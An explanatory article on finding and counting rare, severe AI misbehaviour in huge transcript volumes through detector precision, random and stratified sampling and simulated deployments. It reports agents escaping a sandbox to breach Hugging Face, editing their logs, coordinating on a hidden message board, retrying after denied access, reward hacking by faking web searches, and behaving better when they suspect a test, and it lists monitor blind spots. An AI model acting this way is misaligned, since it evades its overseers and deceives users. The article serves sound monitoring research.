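# Detecting rare, high-severity AI misbehaviour in very large volumes of traffic

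## Why is one-in-a-million misbehaviour so hard to find?

Large language models power both chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Sometimes a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as misleading the user or entering a computer system without permission. Serious failures of this kind are rare. Developers search for them in records of what their models did, using methods that come largely from statistics, medical screening and computer security.

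Suppose a developer's models produce 100 million transcripts a day. A transcript is the record of one conversation or agent run, including tool calls, which are the commands a model uses to operate other software. Suppose also that one transcript in a million contains misbehaviour serious enough that a single case matters. This share, called the incidence, implies 100 severe cases a day, or 36,500 a year. The other 99,999,900 transcripts each day count as harmless here, although some will contain minor faults.

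These round numbers are for illustration, but they are not unrealistically high. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had just one conversation a week, they would produce about 170 million transcripts a day.

There are too many transcripts for people to read, since reading all 100 million at five minutes each would keep about a million people busy full time. In 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI began searching its old records for other incidents. The records came to 50 petabytes. OpenAI estimated that one person would need about 66 million years of uninterrupted reading to get through them if they were all plain English text, according to newmoney's *AI agents*. OpenAI used AI systems to search the records instead, at a cost that The Indian Express put at more than $500,000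 a day.

Developers still need to search live traffic after testing a model, because tests are too small to reliably catch one-in-a-million misbehaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries has roughly one chance in a thousand of catching a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries. Tests also miss failures because real users ask different things from testers. Data from a trial release can partly correct for this, but the gap in scale would remain even if the test queries resembled real ones perfectly.

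Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, explain why these failures become so rare. A language model draws each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution. Many freshly trained models produce undesirable output frequently, and developers then use further training and guardrails to make it improbable. It remains possible, however, and still occurs at the scale of public use. The better this further training works, the less a test of ordinary size can reveal about the failures that remain.

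### What a flag is worth

People can read only a tiny fraction of the traffic, so software has to choose which transcripts they read. A detector is a program that flags transcripts that may contain misbehaviour. Its recall is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. For example, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate correctly classifies 99% of real cases and 99% of harmless transcripts.

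Suppose a detector catches 99% of severe cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. In a day's traffic of 100 million transcripts, 100 of them severe, it flags 99 severe cases and 999,999 harmless transcripts. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases, is therefore about 0.01%. At five minutes per transcript, reviewing each day's flags would take about 10,400 full-time readers, and a typical reader would find a real case about once every five months.

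The general formula is

precision = (recall × incidence) / (recall × incidence + false-positive rate × (1 − incidence)).

When the incidence is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The same thing happens when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, where most positive results are false alarms even if the test is good. The flag raises the probability that a transcript is a severe case about a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, but nearly all flagged transcripts are still false alarms.

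Better recall therefore does almost nothing for precision, since a detector with perfect recall would catch only one more case a day. Precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the 99 cases sit among about 100,000 false alarms. At 0.01%, they sit among 10,000, so roughly one flag in a hundred is real. Half the flags are real only once the false-positive rate has fallen to about one in a million, the same as the incidence itself. That rate is very hard for one program to achieve, so developers chain detectors together, using detectors that need little compute to narrow the traffic for more careful ones. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a program that never flags anything classifies about 99.9999% of transcripts correctly.

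The 99% recall is also optimistic. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring is likely to miss four kinds of behaviour: slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across several agents, agents editing their own activity logs, and the use of a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended. About a fifth of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter their logs, according to Arora's account of the investigation. Improving the detector doesn't help if the evidence has been removed from the transcript before the detector examines it.

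A developer may be unable to confirm even a correct flag. For business customers with strict privacy terms, OpenAI describes an arrangement in which automated review runs on the traffic, but the company sees only the category and severity of each alert unless the customer chooses to share the content. At a precision of 0.01%, a developer in that position could learn little from counting its alerts about how many were real severe cases.

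### Misuse by users, misbehaviour by models

The failures discussed here originate with the model, unlike misuse, in which a user wants help with something harmful and gets it. Both can be rare and severe. Jones and colleagues study them together, with a model that gives out instructions for making chlorine gas as an example of misuse and a model that takes power-seeking actions as an example of misbehaviour.

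A model can misbehave by being deceptive or by acting without authorisation. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over deceptive behaviour. The Indian Express describes a case of unauthorised action, in which an OpenAI agent was asked to synthesise publicly available data on medical spending. When the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, denied it access by one route, the agent tried another.

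Developers built many deployed detectors to catch misuse, which has fairly definite signs. In one test, Jones and colleagues judged whether an answer about chlorine gas was useful by checking whether it contained the word "bleach". When an agent misbehaves while summarising medical spending, there is no such sign. The user is innocent, the topic is dull, and the evidence is in the order of the tool calls and what the agent had permission to do. Developers therefore can't use a detector's recall on misuse to estimate its recall on misbehaviour.

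Arora suggests that a monitor should treat a denial of access followed by another attempt as a red flag. This seems to describe the Medicare case correctly, but across 100 million transcripts it would probably produce many false positives, because agents run into locked files and busy servers all day and quite properly look for another way round. Distinguishing these episodes from misbehaviour requires a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Arora argues that many organisations never write one, which leaves their monitors checking behaviour against a vague idea of what is acceptable.

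### The unit of counting

"One in a million" means little without a unit, such as transcripts or users. Suppose that the day's 100 million transcripts contain ten messages each and come from 50 million users. Suppose also that one million of the transcripts are agent runs, which last two hours on average and account for half of the severe cases. The same traffic then gives four quite different rates, depending on the unit.

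| Unit | Number in a day | Severe cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 billion | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Transcript | 100 million | 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| User | 50 million | 100 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Agent-hour | 2 million | 50 (agent runs only) | 1 in 40,000 |

A developer who wanted a reassuring figure would report the rate per message, because there are so many messages. ChatGPT was already receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. The rate per user is higher, and it grows with the period measured. If the same 50 million people come back every day and each severe case affects a different person, about one user in 1,400 encounters one within a year.

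Rates measured in different units can also change by different amounts over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If the rate of misbehaviour per message stayed constant, their daily exposure would rise by half even though the model was no less safe.

Transcripts are a poor unit for measuring how often agents misbehave, because a two-minute chat and a run of many hours each count as one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw failures that its pre-release tests had not captured, and it paused access. Counting per agent-hour corrects for the length of a run. It also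 shows that severe cases are concentrated in agent runs, which the overall average hides. In the example above, one agent run in 20,000 contains a severe case, compared with about one ordinary conversation in two million.

Some cases also span many transcripts. Roughly 700 agents worked together in the Hugging Face breach, and Arora told The Indian Express that none of them looked suspicious individually. Counted by transcript, this one incident equals a week's worth of severe cases in the running example. Counting by transcript and counting by incident are both valid, but a developer that mixes them will misjudge how often things go wrong and how many independent chances it had to notice.

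### Frequency and damage

The usual way to compare a common small failure with a rare large one is expected harm, the rate multiplied by the damage per case. Suppose an agent falsely claims to have run a software check in one transcript in a thousand, and each false claim wastes $2 of somebody's time. At 100 million transcripts a day, that is 100,000 false claims and $200,000 of damage. If each of the day's 100 severe cases does $50,000 of damage, together they cost $5 million, 25 times as much, though they are a thousandth as common. Yet someone who read a thousand random transcripts would expect to find about one skipped check and would almost certainly find no severe case.

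An average of this kind can be no more accurate than its damage figure, which is often the less reliable of the two inputs. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people. Outsiders therefore had an exact count of the images but very little idea of the harm.

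An average may be the wrong summary for the gravest failures. Jones and colleagues consider risks where even a single failure can be catastrophic, so the useful quantity is the probability of at least one. If each transcript independently has a probability p of containing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in n transcripts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 100 million transcripts a day, a one-in-a-million rate makes at least one failure almost certain every day. A one-in-a-billion rate sounds negligible for a single conversation, but it still gives about a 10% chance of a failure each day and 95% over a month, which can be unacceptable for the service as a whole.

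### Catching, counting and ruling out

A developer may search its traffic to catch a case of misbehaviour in time to act, to estimate how often such cases occur, or to support a claim that they do not occur. A method that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

Catching a case depends on flagging it quickly and on someone recognising what the flag means. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitors and replayed the recorded activity through them. The expanded monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easier test than detecting a new incident, because the people improving the monitors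 knew what had gone wrong.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted the company on 27 June to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The alert was correct, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, and the breach went ahead. An internal team had already seen an agent using the board a month earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no single agent looked suspicious.

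Estimating how often cases occur can be done slowly, but it requires knowing what the search missed, which flagged cases alone can't show. Two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, people briefed on the matter told Seetharaman and colleagues that the company was still working to understand the full scope of its agents' activity.

A detector has to be most reliable when it is used to show that misbehaviour is absent. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. If one run in a million involved severe misbehaviour, there would be only a few dozen cases, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether the monitor would have recognised them.

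## How many transcripts must be read at random?

The simplest way to look for severe cases is to pick transcripts at random and read them. If a share p of all transcripts are severe cases, a randomly picked transcript is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one severe case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same expression gave the chance of at least one failure in a day's traffic, but n is now the number of transcripts someone reads instead of the number the models produce. It applies even when severe cases come in clusters, as when hundreds of agents join one breach, because the reader picks transcripts at random.

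At an incidence of one in a million, reading 100,000 transcripts gives a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one severe case. Reading a million gives a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes about three million. A team of 100 full-time readers, spending five minutes on each transcript, would need about 15 months to read that many. The team could expect to see three of the roughly 44,000 severe cases the service would produce in that time.

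Three cases are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If three turn up in three million transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the incidence runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per million. The relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases found, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 cases. At an incidence of one in a million, finding that many requires reading about 100 million transcripts, as many as the service produces in a day.

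### When the readers find nothing

Suppose the team reads n transcripts and finds no severe case. The incidence may still be above zero, but the team can rule out rates so high that an empty sample would have been very unlikely. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the value of p at which a sample has only a 5% chance of coming back empty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

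Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical writers often trace it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. A surgeon with no disasters in 300 patients can rule out a risk above about 1%, but can't conclude that the risk is zero.

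| Transcripts read | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million case | Upper bound if no case is found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 333 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1 in 3.3 million |

A developer whose staff read 100,000 transcripts and found nothing could rule out, with 95% confidence, an incidence above one in 33,000. With 100 million transcripts a day, there could still be up to 3,000 severe cases a day, 30 times the true number in the running example. The 95% means that if the incidence were above the bound, fewer than 5% of samples this size would contain no cases. The probability that the incidence is below the bound may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand. The bound is valid only if the sample was random, and it applies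 to later traffic only if that traffic resembles the sample.

### Readers who miss cases

The formulas so far assume that readers recognise every severe case they read. If they recognise only a share r of these cases (their recall), a random transcript is both severe and recognised with probability pr. Replacing p with pr gives a detection chance of 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ and an upper bound on p of 3/(nr).

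If one in a million transcripts contains a severe case and readers recognise half of the cases they see, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one by reading three million transcripts. They need to read six million to raise that chance to 95%, or 30 million if they recognise only 10% of cases. Readers are probably least likely to recognise misbehaviour that occurs during routine tasks, and they cannot recognise it if the agent has deleted the evidence from its log.

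Readers also mistake harmless transcripts for misbehaviour. A reader who wrongly reports one harmless transcript in 100,000 would add about 30 false cases to the three real ones in a sample of three million. A developer therefore has to check each reported case before counting it, or the estimated rate will mostly reflect readers' errors.

In practice, developers give large samples to a monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts and judges whether misbehaviour occurred. This makes a sample of a million transcripts feasible, but r is then the monitor's recall, which the developer has to measure.

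### What detectors cannot supply

Reading transcripts at random is very unlikely to catch one-in-a-million cases in time to act. Developers still need random samples to estimate the rate of severe cases without bias, because flagged cases exclude those that every detector missed. Every transcript has the same chance of being selected, whatever it contains, so on average the share of severe cases in the sample matches the share in the traffic.

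Random reading can also turn up kinds of failure that nobody has listed. Someone who builds a detector has to decide what it should look for, so a detector for stolen passwords will miss a model that lies about its sources. A reader who starts without a list can notice either failure, but only if it is common enough to appear in the sample.

OpenAI has tested how much random sampling can reveal about a model before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers pick user messages at random from real conversations with an older model and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next response. An automated search looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the new responses, and monitors measure how often each known kind occurs. After the release, the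 researchers run the same monitors on real traffic to check their forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine covered deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. The study measured rates per response, not per transcript.

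The sample was random only within part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, conversations with file attachments, and Codex, the company's coding agent. An unbiased estimate of the rate in the remaining conversations could be badly wrong for the whole service. In the running example, half of the severe cases occur in agent runs, so a sample of ordinary chats would miss that half.

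### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results. They filed a first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before they first inspected the production results.

Across GPT-5.4 and retrospective forecasts for two earlier models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, and a method that could only tell common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour would also produce a high correlation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of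 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7.

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this assumption overall, but the results did not support this prediction. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. After seeing the results, the researchers found that they had mistyped one of the old model's rates, which made their method look better. With the error, the p-value was 0.20, which would not have supported the prediction either.

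The old rates were hard to improve on because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many categories. The simulation gave a closer estimate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is some support for the method, since developers most want to know about large changes before a release. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much, and across all categories the simulation was no more accurate on average than the old rates.

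The simulation had a clearer advantage over a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in release decisions, which had provoked misbehaviour in the past. When misbehaviour in the categories both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't show how often ordinary users will encounter them.

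A rate estimated precisely from one week's traffic may be a poor estimate of the next week's rate. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks.

Outsiders can use the method too, with some loss of accuracy. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

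### Calculator hacking

The study's best evidence that random sampling can expose an unlisted failure is calculator hacking. Starting with GPT-5.1, models sometimes used their browser tool as a calculator while acting as if they had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated search found the behaviour, so running the search before the release would have warned OpenAI. The behaviour was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. GPT-5.4 later showed it in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, and at that rate a random sample of 10,000 responses has a 97% chance of including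 an example. The result is therefore weak evidence that the search would recognise a severe failure that appeared only once or twice.

Calculator hacking also produced the study's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the actual rate. In 100 million responses, that would mean predicting 1,700 cases when there were 35,200. Using the previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 as the forecast would have underestimated the actual rate by a factor of about three.

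The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. When they had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own release, which removed any difference in what users were asking, the largest errors remained. They suspect the main cause was their software for generating responses, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed. They calculate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A bigger sample would not have fixed the forecast, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the simulation's rate.

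### Simulating agents

Realism is harder to achieve for agents, whose behaviour depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. They then tested whether a third model could tell real runs from simulated ones. When the simulator had none of these resources, the third model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of them, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

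OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks that company staff had given to agents. A monitor graded each final response for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so these counts are large enough to compare the two models.

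Neither model received a level 4 flag, the level for actions that appear to be part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, zero cases in 54,218 tasks gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about one in 18,000, assuming that the monitor would have recognised every case. In the running example, one agent run in 20,000 contains a severe case. At that rate, a sample of 54,218 runs would contain no severe cases about 7% of the time, so a result like OpenAI's could not quite rule that rate out.

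The simulated runs may also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This result supports the comparison between the models more than it supports either model's absolute rate.

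### How rare a failure could the study find?

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate in real ChatGPT traffic. To set that rate, they had to decide how often a behaviour must appear before their search could be trusted to notice it. They assumed that the search would find anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. To keep the total risk of missing one below 5%, they limited the risk for each kind to 0.5%. The threshold is then the smallest rate θ for which

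Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10,

where N is the sample size and the left-hand side is the probability that the behaviour appears fewer than ten times.

A behaviour has to appear 20 times on average before the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times drops to 0.5%. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, that is a rate of one in 35,000, or about 0.003%. The rule of three would give a bound of one in 233,000 for this sample, because it requires only one appearance and covers only one kind of failure. The researchers' threshold is more realistic for an open-ended search, since a strange response that occurs once is easy to dismiss as an accident.

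As predicted, the search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. But the threshold is almost 30 times one in a million, so at 100 million responses a day, a new failure could occur more than 2,800 times a day and still fall below it. A one-in-a-million behaviour has about an even chance of appearing at least once in 700,000 conversations, and about four chances in a billion of appearing ten times. The assumption that ten appearances are enough is also largely untested, since calculator hacking is the only real example.

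OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For example, OpenAI says a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the detection formula, the chance is 9.5%. Raising it to 95% would take 30 million simulated conversations, and seeing the failure 20 times on average would take 200 million.

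More computing power can provide some of that increase, since simulating more traffic needs no extra human readers. The researchers suggest a more efficient method of sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting the estimate for the bias. They warn that even this would fail for dangers that arise only when a new model gains abilities or tools that were never used in the old conversations.

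## How can sampling favour likely cases and still give a true rate?

A developer can read a larger share of the transcripts where severe cases are likely, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the rate. Suppose a program that needs little computing power scores each of the day's 100 million transcripts and marks the top 1%. The million marked transcripts contain 90 of the 100 severe cases, and the other 99 million contain the remaining 10. The developer has time to read 100,000 transcripts, so it randomly picks 90,000 from the marked group and 10,000 from the unmarked group.

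Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and each group is a stratum. The marked transcripts yield about 8 severe cases on average, whereas a uniform random sample of 100,000 would yield 0.1. The raw share of severe cases in the sample is therefore about 80 times the true rate, so the developer has to weight its results.

The usual method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. If πᵢ is the chance that transcript i had of entering the sample, then

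estimated total = sum of 1/πᵢ over all severe cases found.

Each marked transcript had a 9% chance of selection, so a severe case found among them counts as about 11. Each unmarked transcript had a one in 9,900 chance, so a severe case found among those counts as 9,900.

With these weights, the average estimate equals the true number of severe cases. A severe case with selection chance π adds 1/π to the estimate if it is sampled and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1. This fails if π is zero, because a case that can never be sampled adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight.

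A developer can easily create such a gap by accident. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that a slower reasoning model assesses. This saves computing power. But if content is selected only by the classifiers, anything they pass over has no chance of being assessed, and the reasoning model's findings can't give a rate for all the traffic. Sending the reasoning model a small random share of the remaining content would fix this.

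Researchers sometimes assume instead that the omitted traffic contains almost no failures. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, succeed across a whole service. It multiplies the share of traffic that is attacks by an automated attacker's success rate, and treats failures in ordinary traffic as negligible. For misbehaviour that originates with the model, this estimate could be far too low. If one transcript in a million were an attack and half the attacks succeeded, attacks would cause 50 failures in 100 million transcripts. A failure rate of one in a million in ordinary traffic would add another 100.

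### Unbiased but usually too low

The 10,000 unmarked transcripts in the sample contain 0.001 severe cases on average. On about 999 days in 1,000, the developer finds no severe cases among them, and its estimates average 90. On the remaining day it finds one, which adds 9,900 to the estimate. The long-run average is the correct 100, but almost every day's estimate leaves out the ten unmarked cases.

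The unmarked traffic could contain far more than ten cases even after a long run of estimates near 90. If it contained 1,000, a day's reading would miss all of them nine times in ten. By the rule of three, finding none in 10,000 unmarked transcripts leaves a 95% upper bound of about 30,000 severe cases in the unmarked traffic. A uniform sample of 100,000 with no severe cases would give a bound of 3,000 for the whole service. Concentrating on marked transcripts therefore finds 80 times as many cases as uniform sampling but leaves a bound ten times as high.

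The bound falls if the developer keeps reading. If the developer read 10,000 unmarked transcripts a day for a year and found no severe case, the bound would be about 80 cases a day, assuming the rate had not changed.

### Dividing the reading

The standard rule for dividing a sample between strata is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the developer should choose

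n ∝ N × √(p(1 − p))

for each stratum, where N is the number of transcripts in it, p is their incidence and n is the number to read. When p is tiny, the square root is almost exactly √p. A marked transcript is about 890 times as likely to be a severe case as an unmarked one, so the developer should read marked transcripts at about 30 times the rate, because √890 is about 30. It would then read about 23,000 marked transcripts and 77,000 unmarked ones.

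| Division of 100,000 transcripts | Severe cases found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total | Upper bound on unmarked cases if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1,000 marked, 99,000 unmarked) | 0.1 | 316 | 3,000 |
| 90,000 marked, 10,000 unmarked | 8 | 316 | 30,000 |
| Neyman (23,000 marked, 77,000 unmarked) | 2 | 130 | 3,900 |

The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true total of 100. It is the same for uniform reading and for the 90,000/10,000 split, although the split finds far more cases. Each severe case with selection chance π adds about 1/π to the variance, which is the square of the standard error. Under uniform reading, the 100 cases add 1,000 each, for a total of 100,000. Under the split, the 90 marked cases add only 11 each, but the ten unmarked cases add 9,900 each, so the total is again 100,000. The standard errors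 match whenever a developer reads strata in proportion to their incidence, which is why the best rule uses the square root of incidence instead.

Even with Neyman allocation, the standard error for one day is larger than the number of cases. If the developer repeats the sampling every day for 100 days, the standard error of the average daily total falls to about 13, compared with 32 for uniform reading. A developer that mainly wants to catch cases should still spend nearly all its reading on marked transcripts, even though this gives a poorer estimate of the rate.

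The rule also depends on the incidence in each stratum, which the developer is trying to find out. The developer has to guess it from earlier samples, which provide little information about an unmarked stratum where no case has ever been found. If the guess for that stratum is too low, the developer will read too few unmarked transcripts, which makes the mistake hard to discover.

The benefit of stratification depends heavily on the score. If the marked million contained 99 of the 100 cases, the best division would be half and half, and the standard error would fall to about 63. A weak signal helps very little. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) uses users' responses to a model to look for misbehaviour, but users also get annoyed for harmless reasons. If such a signal marked a tenth of the traffic, and the incidence there was only twice the overall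 average, the best division would reduce the variance by about 2%.

### Giving each item its own chance

Sorting transcripts into two groups discards most of the information in their scores. Importance sampling instead gives each transcript its own chance of selection, which rises with its score, and then divides each sampled transcript's contribution to the estimate by that chance. Researchers also apply this method to a model's possible outputs to estimate the rate of behaviour that no one has yet observed.

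Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has run daily for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (scoreᵞ + ε).

The exponent γ controls how strongly the score affects selection. At γ = 0, the score has no effect. The small positive number ε gives even items with scores near zero a chance of selection. Items without a score get a substitute score, such as the day's median, so new content is not left out. A language model then labels the selected items.

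With γ set to 1, violations made up 6 to 11 times as large a share of the sample as when Pinterest selected by views alone. As the running example showed, finding more violations doesn't always improve the estimate, so the researchers also measured precision in a simulation of 300,000 items. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the 95% confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about a further 15%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. When γ is that high, violations with low scores have almost no chance of selection, and if one is selected, its very large weight dominates the estimate.

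If a score were exactly the probability that a transcript is a severe case, the square-root rule would correspond to γ = 0.5, and γ = 1 would be no more precise than sampling transcripts uniformly. But a score that ranks transcripts well may still estimate probability poorly, so Dobi and colleagues recommend choosing γ through short trials.

A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation, making the score much worse at separating violations from other content widened the interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Violations made up half a percent of the simulated items, or 5,000 in a million. If only one item in a million were a violation, the sample would contain so few violations that a developer could hardly tell that its score had deteriorated.

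### Letting one round guide the next

In adaptive sampling, the developer retrains the score on the new labels after each round of reading, then uses the improved score to guide the next round. The method predates today's chatbots. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) describes using a classifier to pick out replies that were probably unsafe, paying people to label them, and retraining the classifier on the results.

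OpenAI's recent method LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation", according to the company's alignment blog. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar numbers. A logistic classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. This takes very little computing power once the embeddings exist, so the classifier can score far more transcripts than a reasoning model could read. The word "recursively" suggests that the reasoning model labels a selection of texts, the classifier learns from those labels, and its new scores determine the next selection.

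*Gandalf the Red* (2025) uses a similar loop when sorting prompts from a game where players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Some types of attack were too rare to find efficiently by labelling prompts at random, so the researchers labelled a few examples and trained a logistic classifier on the embeddings. Their program then repeatedly retrained the classifier and gave a person the prompt it was least certain about to label. They needed only 100 to 200 labels for each type of attack, and the later prompts were often borderline, such as messages that mixed English with another language.

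This is a good way to train a classifier, but the labelled prompts can't give a rate. The program always picked the prompt closest to the classifier's dividing line, so the others had no chance of selection in that round. OpenAI likewise presents LASER as a way to find data for evaluations, not to estimate rates. To get a rate from such a loop, a developer would have to choose transcripts at random, with some chance of selection for each one, and record that chance.

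A developer without those chances can still try to calibrate a collection of difficult cases against past experience. Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating earlier models' results on OpenAI's difficult prompts to the same models' actual rates of misbehaviour, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rates. Their simulated deployment, which started from a uniform sample, gave better predictions than the line in six of the nine categories they could compare. Calibration also requires known rates for earlier models, which a developer lacks for one-in-a-million failures.

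Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, describe Threadsafe, an adaptive system that does estimate rates and trends. It predicts whether each comment in a large collection is toxic, then samples comments in waves for people to label, favouring those that are hard to predict and that matter most to the result. The labels then correct the predictions. Because the researchers know each comment's chance of selection, their estimates of trends are unbiased however bad the predictions are, even if someone built the classifier to mislead them.

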